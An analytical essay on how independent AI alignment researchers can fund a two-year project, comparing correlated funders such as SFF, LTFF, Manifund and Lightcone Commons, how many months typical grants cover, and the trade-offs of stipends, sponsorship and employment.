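Having several funders should help, because one refusal need not end the project. Suppose three funders each have a 40 percent chance of saying yes. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. If all three always make the same decision, the chance is still 40 percent.

Independent backup funders would make a researcher on short grants much more likely to finish the project. Suppose the current funder renews with a 70 percent chance and, if it refuses, the researcher can apply to two others with a 40 percent chance each. The chance of staying funded at each renewal rises to 89 percent, so a two-year project on six-month grants is about as likely to be funded to the end as one on twelve-month grants from a single funder. This assumes the backups decide before the money runs out.

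The 40 percent is generous for an applicant the funder doesn't know. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or about 6 percent, in a programme open to many subjects. At that rate, three independent applications would have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one grant.

Alignment funders share donors. Lightcone Commons listed at least $24 million in tentative funding for its first round, including $10 million from Jaan Tallinn and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn's money depended on other funders putting in $10 million, so the round could have lost his share too if they fell short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) names the Future of Life Institute as a second funder of its late 2023 round, but Tallinn was the only funder in 2025. A researcher who applied to both SFF and the Commons in 2026 was partly asking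 the same donor twice. Chen also suspects that Moskovitz, like Tallinn, is heavily exposed to AI valuations.

Funding shortages that hit all funders at once only slightly lower a researcher's average chance of getting a grant. If three funders all accepted 50 percent of applications in good years and 24 percent in bad years, as LTFF has, and good and bad years were equally common, the average chance of at least one acceptance would be 72 percent. It would be 75 percent if the funders had the same average acceptance rate but varied independently. With shared shortages, though, the chance would be 88 percent in a good year and 56 percent in a bad one, and a researcher can't choose which year a grant ends.

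Shared judgement could matter more, because at least five of the seven evaluators the Commons named for its first round had already worked for SFF or LTFF. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares sat on SFF's 2025 panel, Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of SFF's Speculators, and Caleb Parikh and Oliver Habryka managed LTFF. Parikh also runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which is contributing to the Commons, and advises the Transformative AI Fund.

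Funders also increasingly read the same applications. The Commons imported recent ones from LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and all its funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see an application by default, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. Sharing applications saves applicants a lot of form-filling and may put an unusual idea in front of the one person who likes it. But according to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), evaluators in later rounds will also be able to see earlier evaluators' comments on applicants, so a poor first impression could last longer than one round.

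According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, LTFF's managers, too, may send promising applications to the Transformative AI Fund after deciding not to fund them. The new fund's managers might see value that LTFF's managers missed, but they might also wonder why LTFF said no. Neel Nanda raised this concern about rejected projects when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship through Manifund. He was happy to fund it in full because he thought other funders had missed it, so he didn't have to worry that he was seeing it only because they had turned it down.

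The funders' choices differ, though they partly overlap. Of the twenty projects that got the most from Manifund's regrantors in the 2025 cycle, at least six also appear in SFF's 2025 recommendations. Those six received about 44 percent of the twenty projects' regranted money, and all are organisations or projects run by organisations. No project that looks like one person's research is on both lists, though SFF's requirement for a sponsor could explain some of that. LTFF also turned down Apart Research, which Manifund's regrantors then helped rescue.

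A reasonable guess is somewhere in the middle. Suppose each of the three funders has a 40 percent chance of accepting the project, and they agree completely half the time and decide independently the other half. The chance of at least one acceptance is then 59 percent, slightly less than with two independent funders.

### How many months would real grants buy?

Few actual grants come close to covering a two-year project at $8,000 a month. The three SFF rows in the table subtract an assumed 10 percent for a fiscal sponsor, and the other rows subtract nothing.

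| Grant | Amount | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Median Manifund regrant, 2025 cycle | $6,500 | 0.8 |
| Mean Manifund regrant, all years | $15,400 | 1.9 |
| Median six-month LTFF stipend | $28,875 | 3.6 |
| Manifund's "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models" | $40,000 | 5.0 |
| Median Lightspeed grant to a named person | $51,000 | 6.4 |
| James Payor, SFF 2025 | $202,000 | 22.7 |
| David Lorell, SFF 2025 | $230,000 | 25.9 |
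| John Wentworth, SFF 2025 | $258,000 | 29.0 |

Paying for the whole project through Manifund would take twelve or thirteen average grants, and the programme has only ever had 22 regrantors. One S-process grant could cover it, but all three SFF recipients were already well known to the people evaluating them, so 23 to 29 months may not be the usual result for a newcomer who applies.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund names the charity that receives each grant but not the charity's fee. Payor's money went to the Good Forever Foundation, and Lorell's and Wentworth's went to Lightcone Infrastructure. With no fee, the three amounts would last 25 to 32 months. The $210,000 that Payor kept would last 23.6 months after the assumed fee.

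SFF would have to recommend about $213,300 to leave the researcher with $192,000 after a 10 percent fee. The Commons adds its 5 percent fee on top of the grant and offers individuals fiscal sponsorship. If it charges nothing more for sponsorship, the same 24 months would cost funders $201,600.

An employer's grant has to cover several people. If a group of five spent $8,000 a month on each person and nothing on computing or rent, the $70,000 that SFF recommended for Timaeus without matching conditions in 2025 would last less than two months. To claim a further $206,000 pledge at the matching rate it chose, Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 from other donors. All three sums together would fund the group for almost 14 months. A group without the larger grants that Timaeus had from elsewhere could have had fewer months of guaranteed funding than someone starting a six-month stipend.

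### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Secure months | Waiting time | Whom to persuade | When to persuade them again | Who controls the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month stipend on LTFF's old terms | 6, if it pays $48,000 | Median 29 days, mean 54 | Usually two fund managers | After about 4 months | The researcher |
| Manifund regrant | About 2 | Under a week at best, once a regrantor agrees | One regrantor | Almost immediately | The researcher |
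| SFF's S-process | 23 to 29 for three known researchers | 6 to 8 months, with Speculation Grants usually paid within a month of approval | A Speculator, then at least one Recommender | After about 16 months | The researcher |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 only | About 6 at the median | 39 to 68 days for a decision | At least one of about five evaluators | Never, since the programme ended | The researcher |
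| Lightcone Commons | No typical figure yet | 2 to 5 months, then up to a month for payment | An evaluator or a funder | 3 to 6 months before the money runs out | The researcher |
| Fiscal sponsorship | None of its own, and a 10% fee cuts 24 months to 21.6 | Time to reach an agreement, then payroll | The sponsor as well as a funder | When the grant needs renewing | The researcher, within charity law |
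| Small research organisation | As long as the employer's money lasts | However long hiring takes | The employer, which persuades the funders | Before the employer's grants end | Usually the employer |

The 16 months in the SFF row is based on later rounds following the 2026 calendar. If a two-year grant arrives in December 2026, the researcher has to apply by April 2028 for new money to arrive by December 2028. Those 16 months before reapplying are about four times as long as a six-month stipend allows.

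Waiting eight months, from an April application to a December payment, also costs this researcher $64,000 in living expenses. A median Speculation Grant of $40,000 would cover four and a half of those months after the assumed fee.

### Assumptions that would change the order

The comparison so far assumes that the researcher has already won the first grant, which favours two-year grants because they are harder to get. If only finishing the project matters, applying for a two-year grant is the better choice when it is at least 34 percent as likely to succeed as applying for a first six-month stipend. If every funded month counts equally, the threshold is 63 percent. It is hard to know which measure to use for a theoretical question, because an unfinished proof may be worth nothing or may contain a lemma that someone else needs.

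A newcomer and an established theorist could easily end up on different sides of these thresholds. The chances in this table are invented, and each renewal still has a 70 percent chance of being approved.

| | Chance of first grant | Reach month 24 | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, six-month stipends | 30% | 10% | 4.6 |
| Newcomer, two-year S-process grant | 5% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Established theorist, six-month stipends | 60% | 21% | 9.1 |
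| Established theorist, two-year S-process grant | 50% | 50% | 12.0 |

Living costs matter less to the ranking, because cheaper living extends every grant by the same proportion, but they do change which grants would last two years. At LTFF's median rate, an SFF recommendation of about $128,000 would cover two years after the fee is deducted. At $15,000 a month, even Wentworth's $258,000 would run out in the sixteenth month.

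How the job ranks depends on whether the goal is to keep the researcher paid or to answer the question. Suppose an employer has one year's salary in hand and a 90 percent chance of raising the next, and there is a 25 percent chance that it will move the researcher to another topic after the first year. The researcher then has a 90 percent chance of two years' pay, but only a 68 percent chance of two years on the original question. Compared with working alone on twelve-month grants with a 70 percent renewal chance, the job is slightly worse for the project and much better for the researcher's income. If the employer promised not to change the topic, as Resolution seems to have done for its agent foundations team, the job would be better for both the project and the researcher's income.
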